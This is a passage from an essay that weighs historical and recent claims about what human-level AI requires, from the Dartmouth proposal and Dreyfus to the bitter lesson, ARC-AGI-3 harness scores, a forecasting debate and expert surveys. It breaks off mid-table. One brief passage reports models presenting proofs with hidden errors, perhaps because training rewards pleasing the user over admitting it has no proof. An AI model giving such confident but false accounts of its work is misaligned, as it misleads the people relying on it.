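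- scenarios, about what will follow if something happens, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap and easy to copy
- plans, which say that a certain project would succeed, such as building AI by scanning a brain and simulating it
- issues and metastatements, about obstacles to AI or the field as a whole, such as David Deutsch's claim that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

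Most claims that something is missing belong to the last type, while people who think that nothing is missing usually have a plan.

The first step in testing a past claim about AI is to find the most reasonable version of it that events could prove false. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, for example, puts no limit on what a machine can do, so nobody can test it by watching machines. But the intuition behind it suggests that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, which we can check. The second step is to look for unstated assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas assumes a real program would behave more like a perfect logician, who instantly knows everything that follows from the axioms, than like a person.

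Both steps usually weaken the original claim. Whoever extracts a prediction partly invents it, so its failure may not count against the original author.

### A summer at Dartmouth

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the workshop that gave AI its name. Ten people would spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, in effect assuming that they already had everything essential and only needed to do the work.

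Armstrong and colleagues think this confidence was understandable. The organisers included some of the world's leading experts on computing, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. Computers could already do calculations that had taken highly trained people, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. The hardware was one warning sign. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory (about 9 kilobytes). Anyone who expected such a machine to match a person had to assume that most of what a brain does is unnecessary.

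The timetable was another. A reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong's earlier version of this analysis, suggested comparing the proposal with other ambitious research projects, whose planners often fit their estimates to the time and money available.

Armstrong and colleagues judge the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, because all the tasks proved much harder than the organisers expected and nobody had fully accomplished them by 2014. That judgment is a little harsh, since the proposal promised only progress on the tasks. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did come to the workshop with a program that could prove theorems in logic, though they had developed it beforehand.

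The proposal also started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This may be true, but it suggests that researchers need to describe how people do something before a machine can do it. This turned out to be unnecessary for language, since language models write fluently although nobody has precisely described how people write.

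### Dreyfus and the experts

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that AI researchers repeatedly had an early success, made grand claims and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He said that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, and that people rely on context and on unconscious processes that programs lacked. He concluded that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines.

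The optimism of 1965 did fade, and ambiguity and context remained difficult for decades. But by 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues note, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he had studied but wrong about what digital computers could eventually do. Armstrong and colleagues also credit him with predicting that decent chess programs were a long way off, but in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself and won a tournament game against a human player.

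"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that the Dartmouth proposal should, by any reasonable measure, have been more reliable than Dreyfus's predictions, but that Dreyfus's proved more accurate. The Dartmouth organisers knew from experience what computers could do, while Dreyfus had no background in AI. The usual signs of a good prediction are therefore only weak evidence that it will turn out to be right.

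Research on expert judgement has found that experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems often and soon find out whether they were right. Someone predicting what human-level AI needs has neither advantage. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so the experts disagreed about as much as the non-experts.

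Still, Dreyfus may get too much credit. When Armstrong posted an earlier version of this case study as *AI prediction case study 2*, a reader compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock. Someone who had predicted every year from 1955 to 2004 that there would be no human-level AI within ten years would have been right fifty times without knowing anything about AI. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus was right for the right reasons. That is a good answer on ambiguity and context, where Dreyfus explained what would go wrong. But he based his reasons mostly on the programs of his day, so they gave much less support to a conclusion about every digital computer.

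### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined being locked in a room with written instructions that would let him answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, without knowing what any of the words meant. He argued that a computer following the same instructions would not understand Chinese either.

Searle accepted that a computer might do everything a person does, so his argument is not a claim about what human-level AI, in the sense used here, requires. But Armstrong and colleagues draw three predictions from his paper and the intuitions behind it.

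1. Philosophical progress on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
2. The symbolic AI of the time would not succeed, because its supporters credited simple programs with understanding. SHRDLU, for example, could respond correctly to "pick up a big red block", but it could not apply these ideas outside its small simulated world.
3. If everything else is equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

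They count the first two as correct and say it is too early to judge the third. The second has held up, since most researchers moved to other methods. But the first is only that philosophy *may* help, which could hardly turn out to be false, and the decline of symbolic AI doesn't show that philosophy contributed to it.

The third prediction has done badly so far, since the most capable systems run on ordinary digital chips. But this has not been a fair test, because no project with brain-like components has had comparable resources. Even a clear failure would not refute Searle, because Armstrong and colleagues got the prediction by adding their own assumption that imitating understanding is harder for a machine that has none.

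### Are symbols necessary?

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) made the most ambitious claim of the period about what AI needs. They proposed that a "physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

A physical symbol system is a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and can create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the machine can use it to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process the machine can carry out, as a line in a computer program does. Newell and Simon called such a system "necessary" for general intelligence, meaning that any system with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They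 also called it "sufficient", meaning that people could organize any large enough physical symbol system to have general intelligence.

Newell and Simon presented this claim as a generalization from evidence, not a theorem. Their evidence that symbols are sufficient was the growing number of programs that could solve puzzles, play games and prove theorems. Their evidence that symbols are necessary came from psychology. *Physical symbol system* explains that the claim implies human thinking is a kind of symbol manipulation, and psychologists had successfully modelled some human problem-solving this way. Newell and Simon also counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence, which is unreliable when there may be alternatives no one has thought of yet. They discussed two schools of psychology, behaviourism and Gestalt theory, as rivals, but not neural networks.

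Neural networks have since done much of what people once hoped to do with symbols, but this doesn't refute Newell and Simon's sufficiency claim. Their definition of a physical symbol system fits general-purpose computers very closely. If a neural network running on such a computer reached human-level intelligence, someone would have organized a physical symbol system to be intelligent, as Newell and Simon predicted.

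Newell and Simon's necessity claim, that an intelligent system must work by manipulating expressions that stand for things, has held up less well. Neural networks that recognize faces are good evidence that at least some abilities don't need this, because most of the numbers inside a network don't stand for anything in particular on their own. A defender can reply that the numbers are symbols too, or that a language model manipulates words. But if any number counts as a symbol, almost everything that calculates is a symbol system, and the claim rules out hardly anything. That reading saves the claim by redefining it, since Newell and Simon wanted it to be a specific claim about how intelligent systems are built. Nobody has refuted the original claim for general intelligence, but it has lost much of the evidence that made it plausible.

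### Chess

Newell and Simon also thought any chess system that matched human experts would probably need a very large store of knowledge, since a master seemed to know something like 50,000 patterns. Programs of the time sometimes considered a million or more branches of possible moves, while grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred. Newell and Simon thought that playing well by speed alone was possible in theory but unpromising.

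In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalls finding this far-fetched even in 1979, though he admits hindsight may have affected his memory.

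In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second but could do nothing except play chess, so Hofstadter's claim was false. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responds, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", because its success doesn't explain how people play. That objection is reasonable for someone who wants to understand human thought, but it addresses a different question from the one he asked in 1979.

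Newell and Simon's claim is harder to judge. Deep Blue won mainly by search, though it also had a large collection of openings and detailed rules for judging positions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the best conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. It could search less because it had learned a great deal about chess by playing against itself. So a program can make up for having less knowledge by searching more, and vice versa.

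### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers in machine translation, made a similar claim about language in 1960. He used the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. An English speaker knows that the pen must be a child's playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work this out. A program would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge about the world, and he thought that giving a computer that much was hopeless.

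Current language models get the sentence right, so he was wrong that no imaginable program could. But he was right that good translation takes a great deal of knowledge, in some form. He had not imagined that a program could pick up this knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone entering it. Good translation also did not require general intelligence, since programs could produce understandable translations of most passages years before anyone seriously claimed that AGI had arrived.

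### Claims that held up

Hans Moravec's 1976 argument that computers were still millions of times too weak for intelligence has held up. Every system that people now take seriously as a candidate for human-level AI runs on far more powerful hardware than existed then. Failures like Hofstadter's are easier to notice, because no particular event marks the success of a claim that keeps holding up. If we collected only the failures, we could wrongly conclude that claims about what AI needs are always wrong.

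The table scores six claims twice, first as claims about the methods of their time and then as claims about every possible method.

| Claim | Methods of the time | Every method |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: a program can't tell which "pen" is meant | Borne out | Refuted |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers are near their limit | Mostly borne out | Refuted for chess and translation |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: one-layer networks can't do certain tasks | Proved | Not claimed |
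| Newell and Simon, 1975: expert chess needs a large store of knowledge | Largely borne out | Doubtful after Deep Blue |
| Moravec, 1976: intelligence needs far more computing power | Borne out | Untested |
| Hofstadter, 1979: unbeatable chess needs general intelligence | Refuted | Refuted |

Six famous claims are not a fair sample, so we can't conclude much from the proportions. But the pattern is what we would expect if people can learn a good deal about the methods they know and much less about others. Hofstadter's claim was wrong even about known methods. Programmers in 1979 already knew how to search through chess moves, and most of the later improvement came from faster chips and years of refinement.

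### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argues in four steps that cases like this are the rule. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error.

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
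4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search and learning.

He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding their own insight is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer time, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

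Sutton supports the argument with four cases. The most successful chess programs relied on search, and the most successful Go programs combined search with learning. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did more computing beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for features researchers had chosen, such as edges.

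The cases are less clear-cut than they look. Grandmasters helped IBM improve how Deep Blue judged positions. Sutton himself said that the vision networks of 2019 still had some built-in ideas, such as convolution, which means looking for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. But in 2020 researchers at Google tested a network without convolution. It did slightly worse than comparable networks when they trained it on 1.3 million images and better when they trained it on 300 million. This result and the success of language models since 2019 support Sutton's lesson more than his own examples do, because they came after he had stated it.

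His own examples are weaker evidence because he chose them after computation had already won. A problem on which human insight still works better would not count against him either, because he claims only that the breakthrough will come "eventually". A fair test would start with a list of unsolved problems and a deadline.

*Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, cites two studies that tried to test the idea. One examined twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. That finding reflects what researchers chose to work on more than what works best. The other found that general methods for making learning stable did much better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. This is better evidence because it compares results, but it concerns how general a method is rather than how much computation it uses.

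### Does the lesson extend to human-level AI?

In all four of Sutton's cases, a program can get quick and clear feedback, because it wins or loses a game or researchers can compare its answer with a correct transcript or label. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems the lesson holds for, and suggests that looking for the limit may produce a different bitter lesson. Much human work gives slower and less certain feedback. A head teacher who changes how a school teaches reading may wait years for results, and people may still disagree about what caused them. The record of chess and speech recognition is weaker evidence about such work, unless skills learned on easier problems carry over to it.

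Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives us good reason to doubt anyone who says that engineers must build a particular human insight into a machine. Experts said this about several hard problems and were wrong. But a system may still need to have an insight even if nobody needs to build it in. Sutton advises against building in simple ideas about space and objects, and wants methods that can discover such things instead. This is compatible with the theorem that capable agents must have information about how the world works.

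Go required new ideas as well as more computing power, so the lesson doesn't show that computing power alone will be enough. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. Looking 12 moves ahead in Go means considering (250/35)^12, or about 18 billion, times as many possibilities as in chess. The standard way of skipping useless branches can reduce that factor to about 130,000 at best. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became only about 700 times faster between Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Nobody had a good way to score an unfinished game of Go either. Programmers had to invent new methods that used a lot of computation, including judging a position by playing out many games from it and training neural networks to recognize good moves and positions.

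## What do the successes and failures of present AI systems show?

Programmers could test each new method for Go by checking whether it won more games. Researchers can now test AI systems on thousands of tasks, but they draw opposite conclusions from the results, with some reasoning from the failures.

1. Present AI systems fail at some task Y.
2. People do Y by means of X.
3. So human-level AI requires X.

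Others reason from the successes.

1. Each increase in scale and training has removed some failures.
2. So more of the same will remove the rest.

Both arguments depend on premises that people seldom state. The argument from failure requires that present systems fail at Y because they lack X, that nothing else could do what X does, and that human-level AI has to be able to do Y. The argument from success requires that the remaining failures are of the same kind as those that scale and training have already removed.

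A robot test from November 2026 shows how the first premise can be false. Nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. People usually pick up a box by closing their fingers around it, and the models were bad at grasping. But Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that they sometimes got a box onto a shelf anyway, always by pressing it between the robot's palms. So moving a box doesn't require skill at grasping. None of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, perhaps because a limp shirt is harder to lift between two palms.

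### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but the best AI system scored 0.5 percent at launch. A plausible explanation at the time was that AI lacked something people bring to an unfamiliar game, such as the ability to form a goal.

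OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported a large improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance without any change to the model. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move. The other shortened the record of a long game so the model could keep using it. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings.

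ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and shortens long records. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 scores at different levels of reasoning effort, roughly how much the model thinks before acting.

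| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, each increase in effort helped less than the one before, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as typical. The model already had nearly everything the games require, and most of its remaining failures came from the harness's limits on what it could remember. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would probably play worse too. But someone who saw only the standard harness scores might have thought that the model was close to its limit and needed a new ingredient.

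The standard score is still the right one for comparing models under equal conditions, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats it as the score the benchmark supports. The best standard score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the provider adapter.

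### What justifies the induction?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI argued at length about whether such rapid progress means the remaining failures will disappear too. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 1 percent or less, while Abram Demski began at 50 to 60 percent. They were mostly discussing AI that would far outdo people, but their arguments apply to human-level AI too.

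Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind needs many ideas about how learning and thinking work. Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, and people have found few of them. He sees no strong evidence that present systems contain the rest. The systems of 2025 did badly on really new problems and needed far more data than people do. They also couldn't do things that a person with the same knowledge could have done. He asks "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" when others point to the growing list of tasks that AI can do.

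He compares the trend to carriages with one horse, then two, four and eight, from which someone might conclude that a big enough team will eventually pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other ways to drive them. So a trend can be a good reason to expect progress without being a good reason to think that the present method will produce it. He also expects this trend to weaken, because he thinks much of the recent improvement came from absorbing what people have written, and developers can't get that gain twice.

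Demski replies that developers have already changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. The first GPT models learned to predict text written by people, so at best they could do what people had written down in quantity. In 2022 OpenAI added training on people's judgements of the models' answers. This raised the limit, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. In 2024 developers began to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, keeping the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. This raised the limit again, because a computer can check answers that nobody could have found. For example, finding the two huge prime factors of a number is very hard, but a computer can easily check them by multiplying them together.

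This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system trained on human text can never do better than people. But we can't infer much about what a method will achieve from the most it could achieve. Demski's history also counts against the idea that scale is sufficient, since two of his three steps were new methods. He doesn't hold that idea himself. If training runs grew 568 times larger by July 2030 and nothing else changed, he would give superhuman AI no more than a 10 percent chance by then. He is mostly betting that researchers will soon find whatever is missing.

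Benson-Tilsen's argument has a gap as well. He says that a piece of silicon doesn't contain the right ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge, so general intelligence is probably a long way off. Demski answers that the same reasoning would prove bridges are a long way off, even with engineers working on one. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the engineers make a bridge much more likely. But he says you can't predict that they will finish within a few years unless you know what the first bridge requires and how much of that they have worked out.

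That is right, but it applies to Benson-Tilsen's own forecast too. If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, there may be only one or two. Someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly over a hundred years would still give about 5 percent to the period from mid-2025 to the end of 2030. To justify his 1 percent, Benson-Tilsen needs a positive reason to think the missing ideas are many or hard to find.

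### Obstacles that nobody has named

Mateusz, who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, raised a different objection. In Mateusz's view, Demski can suggest a way around each shortcoming of language models that Benson-Tilsen names, but at some point should generalize from these examples and expect further shortcomings that nobody has described yet.

Demski answers that AI researchers can try again after they fail. Suppose there are 20 hidden problems, and each attempt at one succeeds 95 percent of the time. If a single failure ends everything, as Demski fears it could once AI is superintelligent, the chance of solving all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If researchers can keep trying, they will solve all 20, in an average of about 21 attempts in total.

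If researchers can retry, the important question is how long the obstacles will take to overcome. Demski counts about one major change of training method every two years. At that rate, two missing ideas would take about four years and ten would take twenty. He expects AI to speed this up, because he thinks researchers have many good ideas they have never had time to try. A professor's vision that would take graduate students thirty years to carry out might take a few weeks. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the research that matters would go more than twice as fast, and even at that speed ten ideas would take ten years. He thinks most people never have an idea of the necessary kind, and a genius might have several.

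Researchers also have to notice that they have failed before they can try again. This is easy when a model loses a game. Benson-Tilsen points out that developers mostly train and test models on short tasks with clear results, while evolution selected for whatever helped over a whole lifetime. If some missing ability matters only in scientific work that takes years, each attempt will be slow, and researchers will struggle to tell what went wrong.

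By the end Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30 percent. He had worked out that an early arrival would require either that one or two more changes of method produce AI that can do innovative research, or that scaling alone do so before the money for it runs out around 2028. This argument is better than his first, since others can check whether either condition is coming true.

Unexpected abilities are as hard to list in advance as unexpected obstacles. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against assuming that AI will do only the things on some list, because it will also gain abilities that nobody was considering, some of which will seem obvious afterwards.

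### Continual learning, data efficiency and creativity

In 2025 and 2026, people who said AI lacked something often named continual learning (learning from experience while in use), data efficiency (learning from few examples) or creativity on new problems. Each of these failures has other possible explanations.

| Said to be missing | Perhaps the model is too small | Perhaps the training is at fault | Perhaps the test is at fault |
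|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | A larger model might make better use of its notes | Developers may have given it little practice at long tasks | The harness may delete its reasoning between steps |
| Data efficiency | Larger models usually learn more from each example | Developers had little reason to economize while text was plentiful | The comparison may ignore what evolution built into people |
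| Creativity | A larger model might learn a rule where a small one memorizes cases | Training may reward a convincing answer over an admission of ignorance | The model may have to answer without time to reason |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models are less useful at work than their abilities suggest because they don't improve on the job. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one attempt and giving the next pupil written notes. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

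A machine that couldn't retain anything it learned would be unable to do most people's jobs, but it doesn't follow that it must retain what it learns by changing its own network. In the robot test, each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for later, which is a way to learn from experience without changing the network. Even with saved instructions, the models didn't get the laundry into the machine, as Patel might have predicted, but poor control software could also be to blame. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. With better controls and no change to the model, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

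Benson-Tilsen, Joscha Bach and Yann LeCun all point to how little data people need. Simon Frieder, who helped build a system that won a 2026 ARC Prize, says in the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), that what matters is how efficiently an AI learns to solve new kinds of task. Demski once thought that networks of the present type would always need enormous amounts of data. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. He reports that they matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by adjusting the design and going over the same data more times.

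Benson-Tilsen objected that GPT-2 was far worse than the models of 2025. Demski replied that his old view had implied that even GPT-2's level was impossible with so little data, and that the BabyLM teams had small budgets. The result refutes Demski's old view, but it doesn't establish that the same approach would reach the level of today's models. Benson-Tilsen predicts that for the next few years, even a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by the age of 40 will fall short of the leading models. The prediction is useful because a laboratory could prove it wrong.

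People also use "data efficiency" to mean both training on little data and learning new tasks quickly after training. GPT-6 Astra needed a huge amount of training, but it then learned new games quickly, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Human-level AI has to pick up new work about as fast as people do, and this result is evidence that present methods can produce that ability, at least for small games. The amount of training text affects the cost of building the system, so learning from little text is at most a route-relative requirement, one that applies only to builders who can't get more.

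Creativity is the hardest of the three to define. Benson-Tilsen means by it the ability to form ideas for oneself, as he thinks children do when they work out what a chair is before they learn the word. Demski found that the models he used could explain category theory, a branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly unusual. The models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a hidden error, typically assuming what they were supposed to prove. He suspected training was the cause, because it rewards a model for doing what the user asks, even when the right response is that it has no proof.

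A year later, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. If so, at least one language model can solve problems well beyond those in textbooks. But Benson-Tilsen had predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or do insightful science on their own. Proving a conjecture that somebody else stated doesn't contradict that prediction.

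Another reader of the dialogue thought the missing ingredient was more likely to be agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps. As evidence, he said that no language model had finished a Pokémon game unless people adjusted the software around it as it played. Demski answered that nobody had trained the models for such things. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. This fits Demski's explanation, but also the view that the model had gained some new general ability.

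### What a passed test refutes

When an AI system passes a test that was thought to require a certain ability, either the system has that ability or the test doesn't require it. In July 2025, the best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Anyone who had said that these problems require a creativity that language models lack must now accept either that the problems don't require it or that a language model has it.

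Benson-Tilsen thinks that when a language model does something impressive, people tend to conclude only that it is more intelligent than they thought. They should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought, as Hofstadter had to conclude about chess. Demski worries about the opposite mistake, which is to redefine creativity after each success as whatever machines still can't do. No result could then count against the claim that machines lack creativity.

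ARC Prize reports that, in passing the test, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. This is evidence that it built models of the games rather than finding a trick that made models unnecessary.

Even then, human-level AI might need something that the test doesn't. The Next Web quotes ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI", and ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that the evidence for that is lacking. AI systems also still fail at some tasks that aren't physical. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test on real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, which is less dependable than an employer would want an analyst to be.

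A low score on a new test is weak evidence too, because of how designers choose the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the tasks in the ARC series are hard for AI and easy for people. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved. AI will score low on such a test at first, even if few such tasks exist. The scores may not stay low for long. ARC Prize reported a best competition score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and a year later the winner reached 91.25 percent. We would learn more if the designers looked hard for new tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, and couldn't find any.

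### What removing a part can show

If an AI system fails a test after researchers remove one of its parts, we learn only that this design needed the part, as with the carry lever of the brass adding machine. GPT-6 Astra does much worse at ARC-AGI-3 when it can't keep its reasoning, but that may be partly because it relies on having it, as a person who has always used a calculator does badly without one. Other systems can play the same games very differently. In mid-2026, ARC Prize gave a prize to a small open-source model that turns each game into a programming problem and plays by writing and running code.

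Case and Danger made the most drastic removal in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) by building a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in each puzzle, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. So some puzzles that people designed to be hard for AI can be solved without a neural network or training on trillions of words.

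Case and Danger then combined their program with the neural system that had won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53 percent. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods together are better than either alone. That is true of these two systems, but it isn't evidence that good performance requires both kinds. The neural system had scored about 24 percent by itself. If two solvers succeed on 24 and 13 percent of tasks and their successes are unrelated, at least one of them will succeed on

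1 − (0.76 × 0.87) ≈ 34 percent.

Two neural networks with the same scores and equally different mistakes would have done about as well together.

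## How confident may one be in such a claim, and what would test it?

Test scores usually fit several explanations, so people who make claims about what human-level AI requires often rely on judgement. AI researchers have worked with these systems for years, and we might expect them to sense what is missing even when they can't prove it. How much that sense is worth depends on how they acquired it.

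### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started out disagreeing about how far to trust expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career finding mistakes in people's intuitive judgements, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions.

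1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen.
2. The expert has had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found the signs they were using, including some that were missing from the medical literature. In contrast, Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

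Experts can't tell from how sure they feel whether their judgment is reliable. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he knew how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, not on how good it is.

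Some parts of AI research meet their conditions much better than others.

| Judgement | Are there reliable signs? | When does the researcher find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two settings will train a network faster | Yes | Within hours or days |
| How much better a model will predict text with ten times the computing power | Yes, from smaller models | Within months |
| Whether AI will pass a certain test next year | Some | After a year |
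| What human-level AI requires | Nobody knows | Not so far |

Someone can therefore be excellent at the judgements in the top row and have no skill at the one in the bottom row. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein also think fractionated expertise causes overconfidence, because success at one task makes people feel competent at another. A researcher whose hunches about training are right every week may trust a hunch about the missing ingredient for the same reason.

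### What surveys can add

The hunches of hundreds of researchers may be better evidence than the hunch of one. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report that drew on a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 percent of respondents came from academia and 53 percent from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the main result, which is that 76 percent thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

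The answer depends on what counts as a current approach. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the question as whether adding computing power and data to current models would be enough, which is narrower than asking about current approaches in general. Two researchers could expect the same developments and still answer differently, because one counts a new training method as part of the current approach and the other doesn't. "Unlikely" might also mean a 40 percent chance to one person and 2 percent to another. And although the respondents doubted that current approaches are enough, we can't infer from that what they think is missing or how long it will take to find.

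An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute described a newer survey in a comment on Bouchard's *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025). In it, AI experts and people with good forecasting records gave a median chance of 23 percent to a scenario in which AI can compete with the best human minds and workers by the end of 2030. This is compatible with the earlier result, since someone may doubt that scaling is enough but expect new methods to arrive soon.

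How much weight should 76 percent of 475 people carry? Suppose that each was right 60 percent of the time and reached a view independently, and that the other 114 all disagreed with the 361 in the majority. The survey would then multiply the odds in favour of the majority by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(361 − 114) ≈ 10^43,

which would settle the matter. But researchers read the same papers and use the same models. If their views really come from five independent lines of thought, four of which agree, the factor is only 1.5^3, or about 3.4. And if nobody has any skill at this kind of question, each is right half the time and the factor is 1, however many people answer.

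So the survey is a poor reason to adopt the majority's view, but the disagreement is a reason for people on both sides to be less sure. When informed people draw very different conclusions from much the same evidence, some of them must be misjudging it, and nobody has a track record on this question that would show who. The exception is a person with an argument that others can check. Once Karatsuba had written down his faster way to multiply, for example, he had no reason to defer to Kolmogorov.

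### Multiplying ten requirements

People can also become too confident by combining many modest judgements. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, and estimates the probability of each by 2043, given that the earlier ones happen.

| Step | Probability |
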